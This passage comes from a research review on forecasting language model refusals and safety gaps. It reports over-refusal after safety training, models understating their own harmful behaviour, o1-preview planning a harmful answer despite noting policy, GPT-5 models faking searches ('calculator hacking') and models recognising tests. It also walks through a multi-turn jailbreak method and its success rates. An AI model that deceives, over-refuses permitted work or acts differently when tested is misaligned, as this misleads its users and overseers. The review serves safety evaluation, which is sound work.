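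Other researchers use different definitions of refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) scored a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve stock phrases, such as an apology. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructed human raters to also count replies that seem helpful but withhold the core information. A friendly but evasive reply is therefore a refusal only under the second definition. People also disagree about individual replies. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three of the authors labelled replies to 450 prompts and disagreed on some, including replies that asked for clarification or corrected a false premise.

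### Later tests of self-prediction

No independent replication of Gondil's preprint seems to have appeared. The closest later work, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), asked 18 models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. For safety requests, one of these was whether changing the prompt would turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse. That question is closer to what a developer wants to know about natural shift than whether a model will refuse one particular message.

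Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of the best constant guess from the model's score, because a model whose response changes only 5% of the time can score 95% by always predicting no change. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147 on a scale from −1 to 1. That average covers maths, coding and bias as well as safety, and it probably overstates the models' ability, since the constant guess counts as zero on two of the nine tasks. The same method would reduce Sonnet 4's 93.0% in Gondil's study to about 0.19.

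In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 made a sensible but wrong prediction about its own refusals. It had answered a journalist's question about substances that bodybuilders abuse, and Zeng and colleagues asked it which of three added instructions was most likely to make it refuse. It picked the instruction to assume malicious intent, as most people would, but it still answered in all five tries with that instruction. It refused only when told to use a particular output format, and only once in five tries. A single refusal is weak evidence, but general knowledge about safety training would not predict an effect like this.

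The flattering bias also seems to get worse when the behaviour is obviously bad. On PropensityBench, a test of misuse by AI agents, Blandfort and Pawar found that models asked about themselves almost uniformly denied the behaviour, understating its rate by 42 percentage points on average. These predictions did not correlate with the models' measured behaviour (0.00), while predictions about AI agents in general correlated with it weakly (0.26). The models may be able to predict their harmful behaviour but not report it, in which case better questions could draw out more accurate predictions.

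Training also helps, but the model trained to predict doesn't have to be the target. Zeng and colleagues improved three open models' predictions with reinforcement learning, and a Qwen model then predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. However, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B each had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour in one task. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on records of their own and each other's behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar gave a target's past results to both the target and an outside model, and the outside model predicted the target's behaviour better (a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19). A developer with good records of a model's refusals could therefore give them to whichever model predicts best.

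### Signals inside the model

A developer who can inspect a model's internal activity can try to predict its refusals without asking it. Developers usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the model's behaviour from the numbers the model computes while processing a request. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of how emotional wording causes over-refusal, reads this activity just before the model begins its reply. It trains a probe on regular requests, then uses it to measure how far the activity for a given request shifts towards refusal.

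Probes can predict refusals fairly accurately. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) reports a probe trained on replies to jailbreak prompts, harmless chat and harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The probe was 89% accurate, compared with about 52% for always guessing refusal. But it reads the model's activity after the model has finished its step-by-step reasoning, when the model may already have written down its decision. The mix of sources also makes prediction easier, because jailbreak prompts look very different from ordinary chat.

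Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, removed much of the help that topic and wording can give a probe by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic in nearly the same words. Probes that read the end of the prompt told the two apart with 82% to 86% accuracy in six models. But the researchers kept only pairs in which all six models refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. Harm and refusal therefore always coincided, unlike in a safety gap, where a model answers a harmful request. The probes could have been detecting either harm or refusal.

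Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied those cases in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chat software adds markers after the user's message to show that it has ended. The researchers recorded three small models' activity at the last word of the message and at the last marker. At each point, they averaged the activity for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered, then checked which average the misjudged requests resembled. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer mostly resembled the refused harmful requests at the last word, but resembled the answered harmless ones by the last marker. The models' activity apparently encoded the harm, but they answered anyway.

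A second experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer was no. Artificially strengthening the harm signal pushed the models towards answering yes, but when the refusal signal was strengthened, they still answered no. If the two signals were the same, strengthening either one should have had the same effect.

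This suggests a way to find safety gaps without relying on a model's description of itself. A developer could run many requests through a model and select those that register as harmful at the first point and as acceptable at the second. Zhao and colleagues did not build this tool, but they did use the harm signal to build a detector of unsafe requests that matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. Their evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and describes averages over groups of requests, so it does not show how reliably the method would flag a single request. The method would also miss any request that does not register as harmful at the first point.

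A probe learns from labelled replies, so its predictions depend on how the labels define refusal, which is disputed. It may also fail on kinds of request that were missing from its training data, although Klerings and colleagues' harm classifier still worked across grammatical forms. Nobody seems to have compared a probe's predictions with a model's own forecasts on the same requests, which would show whether asking the model adds anything for a developer who already has access to its internals.

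## Whether a model can name the inputs that expose its gaps

A model's forecasts help only once someone has come up with requests to ask about, so a developer would save more work if the model could propose the requests itself. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that models can do this. It found that GPT-4o's associations between harmful and innocent subjects could be used to find conversations in which safeguards failed, both in other models and in GPT-4o itself.

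The study tested six target models on harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. GPT-4o was the finder, the model that proposes the inputs. It prepared three conversations for each request, with up to five user messages in each. GPT-4o also judged the answers, and the attack succeeded on a request if any of the three conversations drew an answer with the highest of five harm scores. On average, the attack succeeded on 77.7% of requests, compared with 50.8% for the best of ten rival methods. Because GPT-4o planned the conversations to draw out harmful answers, the results are evidence about adversarial shift.

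Their argument has four premises:

1. Pre-training leaves a model with associations between harmful subjects and innocent ones.
2. Safety training covers only some of these associations.
3. The model can list them when someone asks.
4. The ones it lists mark safety gaps.

### Testing the premises

The claim that models store such associations is probably uncontroversial, because GPT-4o produced them on demand for the test requests and must have learned them.

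The evidence that safety training covers only some of these messages is indirect, because Ren and colleagues did not examine the targets' safety training data. They ran the messages through the safety model Llama Guard 2, which rated them much less likely to be unsafe than the original requests. Thin coverage would fit this result, but so would most of the messages being harmless on their own, in which case a model that refused them would be over-refusing. Gaps in coverage may also not explain every failure. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons in writing before it answers, gave harmful answers for 60% of the requests. In one printed example, the model noted OpenAI's content policy in its reasoning and then planned the harmful answer, so it seems to have recognised the harm and helped anyway.

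GPT-4o could list associations, but the researchers gave it six categories to fill in, so the experiment did not test its unprompted ideas about where safeguards are weak. Each category alone led GPT-4o to give harmful answers on 32% to 52% of requests, and at least one of the six did so on 80%. If the categories had worked independently, that figure would have been about 97%. They therefore tended to succeed on the same requests, which suggests that whether a safeguard fails depends partly on the harmful subject and not only on the association used. For the remaining 20% of requests, GPT-4o may have missed associations that would have worked, or there may have been no gap to find.

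Ren and colleagues ran the conversations to establish that the listed associations mark gaps. GPT-4o never predicted which conversations would succeed or which model would fail. Of the four abilities, it showed that it could produce failures, as Perez and colleagues' question-writing model did, but it showed no self-prediction, so saying that it "knows" the gaps is a strong claim.

The experiment also lacks a control that would show how much the associations contributed. The researchers could have prepared conversations in the same way from associations supplied by a person, a search engine or another model, or from ones picked at random. Some of the success may be due to the conversations' length and planning instead. Length did matter for some targets. When the limit rose from two messages per conversation to five, the success rate rose from 51.0% to 84.5% on GPT-4o and from 41.5% to 78.5%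 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### One finder and several targets

Even if all four premises hold, it doesn't follow that a model knows its *own* gaps. The most relevant results are the success rates of GPT-4o's conversations on different targets, first as it had written them in advance and then with changes made in response to each target's replies:

| Target | Written in advance | Adapted to the target | Gain |
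|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 84.5% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.0% | 85.5% | 10.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.0% | 79.0% | 11.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.5% | 78.5% | 13.0 |

The conversations written in advance worked best on GPT-4o itself, as we would expect if the model knew its own gaps. But they worked only 5.5 points more often on GPT-4o than on Llama 3 70B, which could easily be due to chance. The published percentages suggest a test of 200 requests, which would give a margin of error of about 8 points. The 15-point difference between GPT-4o and Claude is unlikely to be due to chance, but Claude may just have had better safeguards.

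A crossed test could separate these explanations, but it would need a second finder, such as Claude. Ren and colleagues used only GPT-4o as the finder in these tests.

Other results in the paper are evidence against self-knowledge. With adaptation, Llama 3 70B was at least as easy a target as GPT-4o. With at most two messages, GPT-4o's conversations succeeded on 74.0% of requests against Llama 3 70B and 67.0% against Llama 3 8B, but 51.0% against GPT-4o itself. These results don't rule out self-knowledge, because a model with special insight into its own weaknesses could still do worse against itself than against a much weaker target. They also show that the ranking of targets depends on conversation length.

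The gains from adaptation are more suggestive. Adaptation corrects for wrong expectations about how a target will reply, and it helped GPT-4o least when the target was itself or GPT-3.5. Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 started from almost the same rate, but adaptation raised the rate by 10.5 points for Llama 3 70B and 4.0 points for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o may therefore have predicted the replies of OpenAI's models better than those of other companies' models. With 200 requests, though, the difference could easily be due to chance. And because the gain was also small for GPT-3.5, similarity between OpenAI's models would explain the pattern as well as self-knowledge would.

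GPT-4o judged its own answers, which could also have distorted the comparison. Ren and colleagues checked the judge against the majority vote of ten human labels on what appears to be a small sample. People counted 88% of the attacks on GPT-4o and 70% of those on Claude as successful, while the judge counted 82% and 74%. If anything, the judge understated GPT-4o's weakness relative to Claude's, so its errors do not seem to have created GPT-4o's high rate, although they may have narrowed the differences between targets.

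The researchers attribute the success on other models to shared weaknesses. They expected conversations written without access to a target model to expose its gaps because models learn from similar text and so tend to reply, and fail, in similar ways. The paper's title is easier to defend if "their" refers to language models as a group, since one model's general knowledge did reveal gaps in several models. The experiment does not establish the other reading, that each model knows its own gaps.

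### Shared and model-specific weaknesses

How far models share their weaknesses is hard to measure on commercial systems, which differ in too many ways at once. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used small models that differ in known ways. The study started with 25 pre-training datasets and ran pre-training three times on each, varying the random initialization and the order of the data. Two copies of each of the 75 resulting models then received the same safety training with the examples in different orders, which produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each.

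Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated how often each prompt got past refusal, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. They also took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and measured how often they worked on the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation of success rates | How often one model's worst prompts worked on the other, relative to the first |
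|---|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| The same data, in separate runs | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 91.9% |

These models share a large part of their weaknesses. Even with different data and separate runs, one model's rates account for about 61% of the variation in another's (0.779 squared), and the worst prompts for one are almost as bad for the other. A finder could therefore do well against itself and most other models without any specific knowledge of itself. GPT-4o's success against other companies' models is consistent with such shared weaknesses.

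The remaining part is specific to the individual training run. When the safety training was repeated, the attack wording that had worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs. This fell to 27% after a new pre-training run on the same data. Using 50 randomly chosen prompts, Chang and colleagues could also pick the right run out of 75 by its weaknesses in 98% of attempts. Even three versions of one pre-training run, with the same starting numbers and the same data in the same order, had a correlation of only 0.844, because tiny differences in how the hardware carries out calculations had made training diverge.

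Even an outsider who knew everything about a model's training data could not predict the weaknesses specific to its training run, so privileged access would be most valuable for finding these. Ren and colleagues' design does not measure them separately, because its success rates combine shared and specific weaknesses.

The proportions may be quite different in commercial models. Chang and colleagues' models are tiny by current standards and mostly had the same safety training. Each company uses its own, which probably makes commercial models less alike. The study counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success, whether or not it was harmful. Its automatic judge missed many refusals, and correcting for this lowers the average success rate from 53% to about 28%. The difference between shared and separate runs remained when the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand, though with a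 wide margin of error.

Targets also differ in their overall strength, and a single-message test may not reveal it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports four open models that never failed under its single-message attack. When the attack spread the request over several messages, with a monitoring system switched on, their failure rates were 5.0% for OLMo 3.1, 21.0% for Gemma 4, 34.9% for Qwen 3.6 and 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ran the same automated search on three models, with 15,000 queries each. The search found prompts above their threshold for harm throughout most of the area it explored for Llama 3 8B and none for GPT-5 Mini. The evidence is weak because models scored both the prompts and the answers, and the search explored different areas for each target. But differences this large could easily hide a modest self-advantage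 in a study with one finder.

### Later tests of the same method

Ren and colleagues tested models dating from November 2023 to September 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the chat models people use in late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a re-test on current closed models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which used different attacks, found that success rates stayed close to zero against Claude models but rose sharply against some other recent models. A re-test would probably find much lower rates than in 2024 for at least some companies' models.

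*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the method, along with other methods, on small open models. It used a different finder, WizardLM-2 8x22B, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The method's success rate was 54.0% on Gemma 3 1B, 58.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and 46.3% on Qwen 3.5 9B, a model from 2026. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on using GPT-4o as the finder, and it persists in some newer models.

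It would be unsafe to compare Li and colleagues' rates with the original ones. Their paper lists 600 test items, which may be 200 requests with three conversations each. If so, their rates are per conversation and would be lower than a rate that counts the best of three. The paper also appears to contain a copying error, because Qwen 3.5 27B and Llama 3.1 8B have identical scores before repair on all seven multi-turn tests. WizardLM was not one of the targets, so this second finder does not fill the missing row of the grid.

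The original rates may be hard to reproduce. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of Ren's co-authors, tested Llama 3 8B with the same method and report a rate of 58.5%, about 20 points below the earlier figure. They do not explain the difference, which is larger than the 15-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude that looked most like evidence of self-knowledge.

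### Repairing the gaps

If the conversations expose real gaps, a developer should be able to use them to fix those gaps. Ren and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on conversations with a refusal placed where a model had first given a harmful answer. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate the refusals, with representation-level training, which changes the internal activity that precedes a harmful answer.

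| Training | Requests that still drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on multi-turn conversations | 32.0% |
| Representation-level training on single messages | 28.0% |
| Representation-level training on multi-turn conversations | 16.5% |

Most of the improvement did not require the multi-turn conversations. Representation-level training on single messages, with no examples of the gap, lowered the rate by 50 points, and switching to multi-turn conversations lowered it by another 11.5. The training method mattered at least as much as the examples, since the same conversations left a rate of 32.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 16.5% with representation-level training. Adding more examples of the same kind helped little, as ordinary fine-tuning reached 34% with 500 examples and 32% with 1,680.

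Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Using only single-message examples, their training method cut the rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 58.2% to 22.1%. Several other methods barely changed it when given the same examples. A gap can therefore close without anyone naming it if the training generalizes well enough.

The repair also used no information from Llama about its own weaknesses. WizardLM-2 8x22B proposed the training conversations, and the researchers kept those that succeeded against a DeepSeek model. Training on these conversations, with refusals added, then protected Llama against conversations written by GPT-4o. This is probably the paper's best evidence that models from different companies share weaknesses, and it suggests that developers can use examples collected from one model to help repair another.

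Ordinary fine-tuning made the model somewhat less helpful. Its score fell from 77.9 to 73.3 on school maths problems, from 58.5 to 52.4 on programming tasks and from 6.6 to 6.0 on a test of open-ended conversation, while its general knowledge stayed about the same. Ren and colleagues give no such scores for the representation-level version, which had the best safety result, and they did not measure over-refusal for either version.

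Lu and colleagues did measure over-refusal. In their tests, representation-level training with the same conversations cut the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 58.5% to 16.5%. But the refusal rate on one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 13.7% to 52.0%. They warn that over-refusal on this scale makes the attack success rate unreliable. Their own method also trains the model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. It reached the same 16.5% with a refusal rate of 28.7%, so some of the over-refusal was avoidable.

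The repair also reduced failures in kinds of conversation it was not trained on, but it left much of the wider weakness in place. In Lu and colleagues' tests, representation-level training cut the success rates of two other multi-turn attack methods from 25.0% to 0.5% and from 34.0% to 10.0%, though over-refusal probably accounts for some of the drop. *X-Teaming* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, after training on Ren and colleagues' conversations, failed 8.9% of the time on their kind of test. On a different multi-turn test it failed 49.1% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a version trained without those conversations.

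Li and colleagues' training, which didn't use the conversations, left a similar difference. On Qwen 3.5 9B, it reduced the success rate of Ren and colleagues' method from 46.3% to 16.8%, but reduced that of the test from *X-Teaming* only from 95.0% to 76.7%. A developer who checked the repair using only Ren and colleagues' method would have missed most of the remaining gaps.

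## Searching for failures and sampling ordinary use

A developer who finds a gap by searching, whether with Ren and colleagues' conversations or any other method, learns that the model can fail in that way but not how often users will run into the failure. To estimate that, the developer needs a representative sample of what users send.

Searching for failures and sampling ordinary use both produce failure rates, but the rates have different denominators. In a made-up example, one user message in 1,000 asks for harmful help, and the model gives it in response to 10% of those requests. A red team that sends only such requests would measure a failure rate of about 10%. Someone who reads a random sample of all the model's replies would find harmful help in about 0.01% of them.

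### Simulating a release

Developers want the second kind of rate before they release a model, when no user has talked to it yet. OpenAI's solution is to borrow conversations from the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
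2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the instructions that an automated judge will use for each kind of misbehaviour, and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The developer doesn't have to guess where the gaps are, and the new model doesn't have to predict its own behaviour.

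The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as help with violent crime or unsafe answers about self-harm, and these are the closest to safety gaps. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

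The sample left out business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who do not let the company train on their data. People with harmful aims may be more likely to use temporary chats or opt out of training. If so, the measured rates of harmful help are too low. But the same exclusions applied before and after each release, so they should have less effect on the accuracy of the forecasts.

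The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in March 2026, before the release, and replaced them in April after improving the simulation. The final forecasts were not strictly made before the release, but the researchers had not yet looked at the production results, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit them.

### How well the forecasts did

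OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real user messages selected because they made earlier models misbehave. The test therefore has the same weakness as ImageNet-A. It covers nine of the categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons across the three changes of model. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right on 8 and Challenging Prompts on 9, about what guessing would achieve.

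The difference between 12 and 7 is less impressive when the cases are broken down. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No release failed any of its extremism prompts, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. That is fair, since a test that always scores zero can't reveal a change. But for the other kinds of content, the simulation got 9 out of 10 right and Challenging Prompts got 7, and the methods disagreed on only two cases. Only four of the 13 large changes came from the GPT-5.4 study with frozen forecasts. The simulation got all four right and Challenging Prompts got two.

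A stronger reason to prefer the simulation is that it estimates a rate directly. To get a rate from Challenging Prompts, the researchers had to fit a line relating earlier models' test scores to their real rates. These are some of the results Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast by simulation | GPT-5.4, estimate from Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.4, real rate |
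|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | Not covered | 35.2 |

The row for non-violent wrongdoing shows how a collection of known failures can mislead. GPT-5.2 failed on 7.7% of the collected prompts in this category and GPT-5.4 failed on none, but in real use the failure rate fell only from about 13 to 11 per 100,000. OpenAI may have fixed the failures it knew about while others remained.

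Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the simulation was no better on average than the simplest possible forecast, which is that every rate stays the same as for the previous model (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and 3 of the other 9. The 8 of 11 result favours the simulation because it includes only cases where the no-change forecast was badly wrong, and a developer can't pick those out before the release.

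The simulation is still useful, because assuming no change can never warn of one. But some of the other published figures are less impressive than they sound. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The real rates for GPT-5.4 ran from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000, so any forecast that gets the order of magnitude right will correlate strongly with them. The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts in estimating rates is also uncertain. The p-value was 0.047, and the researchers decline to call the finding confirmatory because they corrected an error after seeing the results.

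The worst error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behavior 21-fold, while assuming the rate would stay the same would have underestimated it about threefold. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the simulated and live environments, and say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

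The forecast for extremism was also too low for GPT-5.4, but this may just be chance. The researchers had roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, and in a sample of that size a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 amounts to two or three replies. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Measuring the shift itself

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. A perfect simulated environment would reproduce the real rates, so any difference comes from the environment. Comparing this run with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's users shows how much the change in conversations mattered.

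The second comparison is a rare direct measurement of natural distribution shift, because the model and the environment stay the same and only the conversations differ. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so ordinary changes in what people sent to ChatGPT over a few months moved some rates noticeably but none drastically. The study did not try to measure the shift between safety training and ordinary use, which is much larger.

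Rates also varied from week to week under a single model, and the typical variation was larger than the typical difference between successive models. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions. Williams and colleagues conclude that forecasts would probably improve if they used only the most recent conversations.

A random sample can also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automatic search in step 3 would have found it before that release. This result is encouraging, but it covers one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about that behaviour when they ran the check.

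### When a model recognises a test

Sampling real conversations has another advantage over purpose-built tests because it is less likely to trigger evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that is more careful when it recognises a test will look safer in that test than it is.

Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It answered yes for 5.38% of real conversations, 5.12% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a particular name. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

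A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. The researchers also looked for signs of awareness in the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while answering. The model explicitly considered that it might be in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. The rate was 1.2% in tests of whether it would cheat at tasks and 26.8% in tests of whether it would scheme against its developers. These rates are all much lower than the near-100% detection rates, although a model may also notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

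One of the conventional tests in this comparison measured over-refusal, but none seems to have measured whether the model refuses harmful requests or resists jailbreaks. The results therefore don't show how often a model recognises a red team's requests as tests. OpenAI also notes that many of its existing tests use real user messages and don't have this problem. When a model does recognise a test, this mainly casts doubt on good results. A red team that gets a harmful answer has found a real failure whether or not the model recognised the test, but a refusal is less informative because the model might have answered an ordinary user.

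### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. OpenAI had its recent models write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior in those replies with the rates in real use. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. Estimates from the public data also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

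This is a fairly good result for conversations two or three years old, and it suggests that ordinary chat has not changed drastically. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, singled out six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks, and the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains very little such work. It is also poorly suited to finding safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows, because in about two thirds of the sampled conversations the user had sent at most two messages.

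Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that stages invented scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked these 11 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.973, even though one samples ordinary use and the other searches for failures.

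The agreement could mean that everyday failures are a good guide to serious ones. It could also mean that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failures, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare, severe harm. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right. The judge, an OpenAI model, might also favour OpenAI's models, although an older OpenAI model produced nearly the same ranking.

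### What a clean result proves

Whichever way testers choose their inputs, they will sometimes find no failures at all. How much that proves depends on the number of independent trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 520 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. This is enough to rule out a rate of 1%, but a model used millions of times a day could fail thousands of times a day even at a rate well under 0.6%.

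Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a flawed model would pass such a test. This table gives the chance of seeing no failures at all:

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
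| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first column matches the size of AdvBench, the public test set that supplied Gondil's clearly harmful requests. The second column matches the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed.

Developers often want to know whether a new model is safer than an acceptable limit, and for that the relevant number is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses:

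likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.1% or 0.05%. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%.

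A clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. When comparing the two higher rates, a single failure in 520 prompts would favour the safer hypothesis, because a model that fails 1% of the time should have failed about five times. At the two lower rates, a single failure is slightly stronger evidence than a clean result. Kaur uses such comparisons to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. Benchmarks can rule out common failures, and anyone can calculate in advance which failure rates a given benchmark is too small to rule out.

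These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is rarely true of safety tests. Testers often write several prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, as Zhou and colleagues found with their reworded requests. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274, and the upper bound rises from about 0.6% to about 1.1%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a model of the dependence for published figures.

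The more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to the kind of input tested. A model might refuse every request in a benchmark and still fail on most requests of a kind the benchmark leaves out. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the messages. This is unsurprising, since most real messages are harmless, but it means that nobody can use even a perfect benchmark score to infer the failure rate in ordinary use.

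### What a successful attack proves

A harmful answer proves that the model can fail, even if it refuses many other requests. It is harder to judge from that answer whether the model is less safe than it should be, because a skilled attacker may also succeed against models that most people would accept as safe.

Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, a failed attempt against a new model lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. If the team instead breaks 85% of the safe models, one failed attempt lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and even five independent failed attempts lower them by less than a factor of 8. A success raises the odds by only about 6%. The team's attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone is not enough to judge how informative its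 results are.

A red team that wants to support a claim about safety should therefore try its attacks on two reference models, one that has the flaw and one that is acceptably safe. The second is harder to find because people have to agree on what counts as acceptable. Few developers publish results from such tests. The team should also count each campaign as a single trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages in it, because each message is adapted to the last reply.

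### From a small test to a large deployment

A small test reveals more if it measures how close the model came to failing on each request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 plainly harmful requests. With one answer per request and no randomness, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The judge could have wrongly labeled any of the 10,000 answers harmful, so the higher figures are probably overestimates, but many of the refusals in the single-answer test clearly depended on chance.

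Jones and colleagues use such probabilities to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. For each test request, they estimate the probability p of a harmful answer. They then convert it to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Among the requests most likely to cause failures, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of requests in the deployment.

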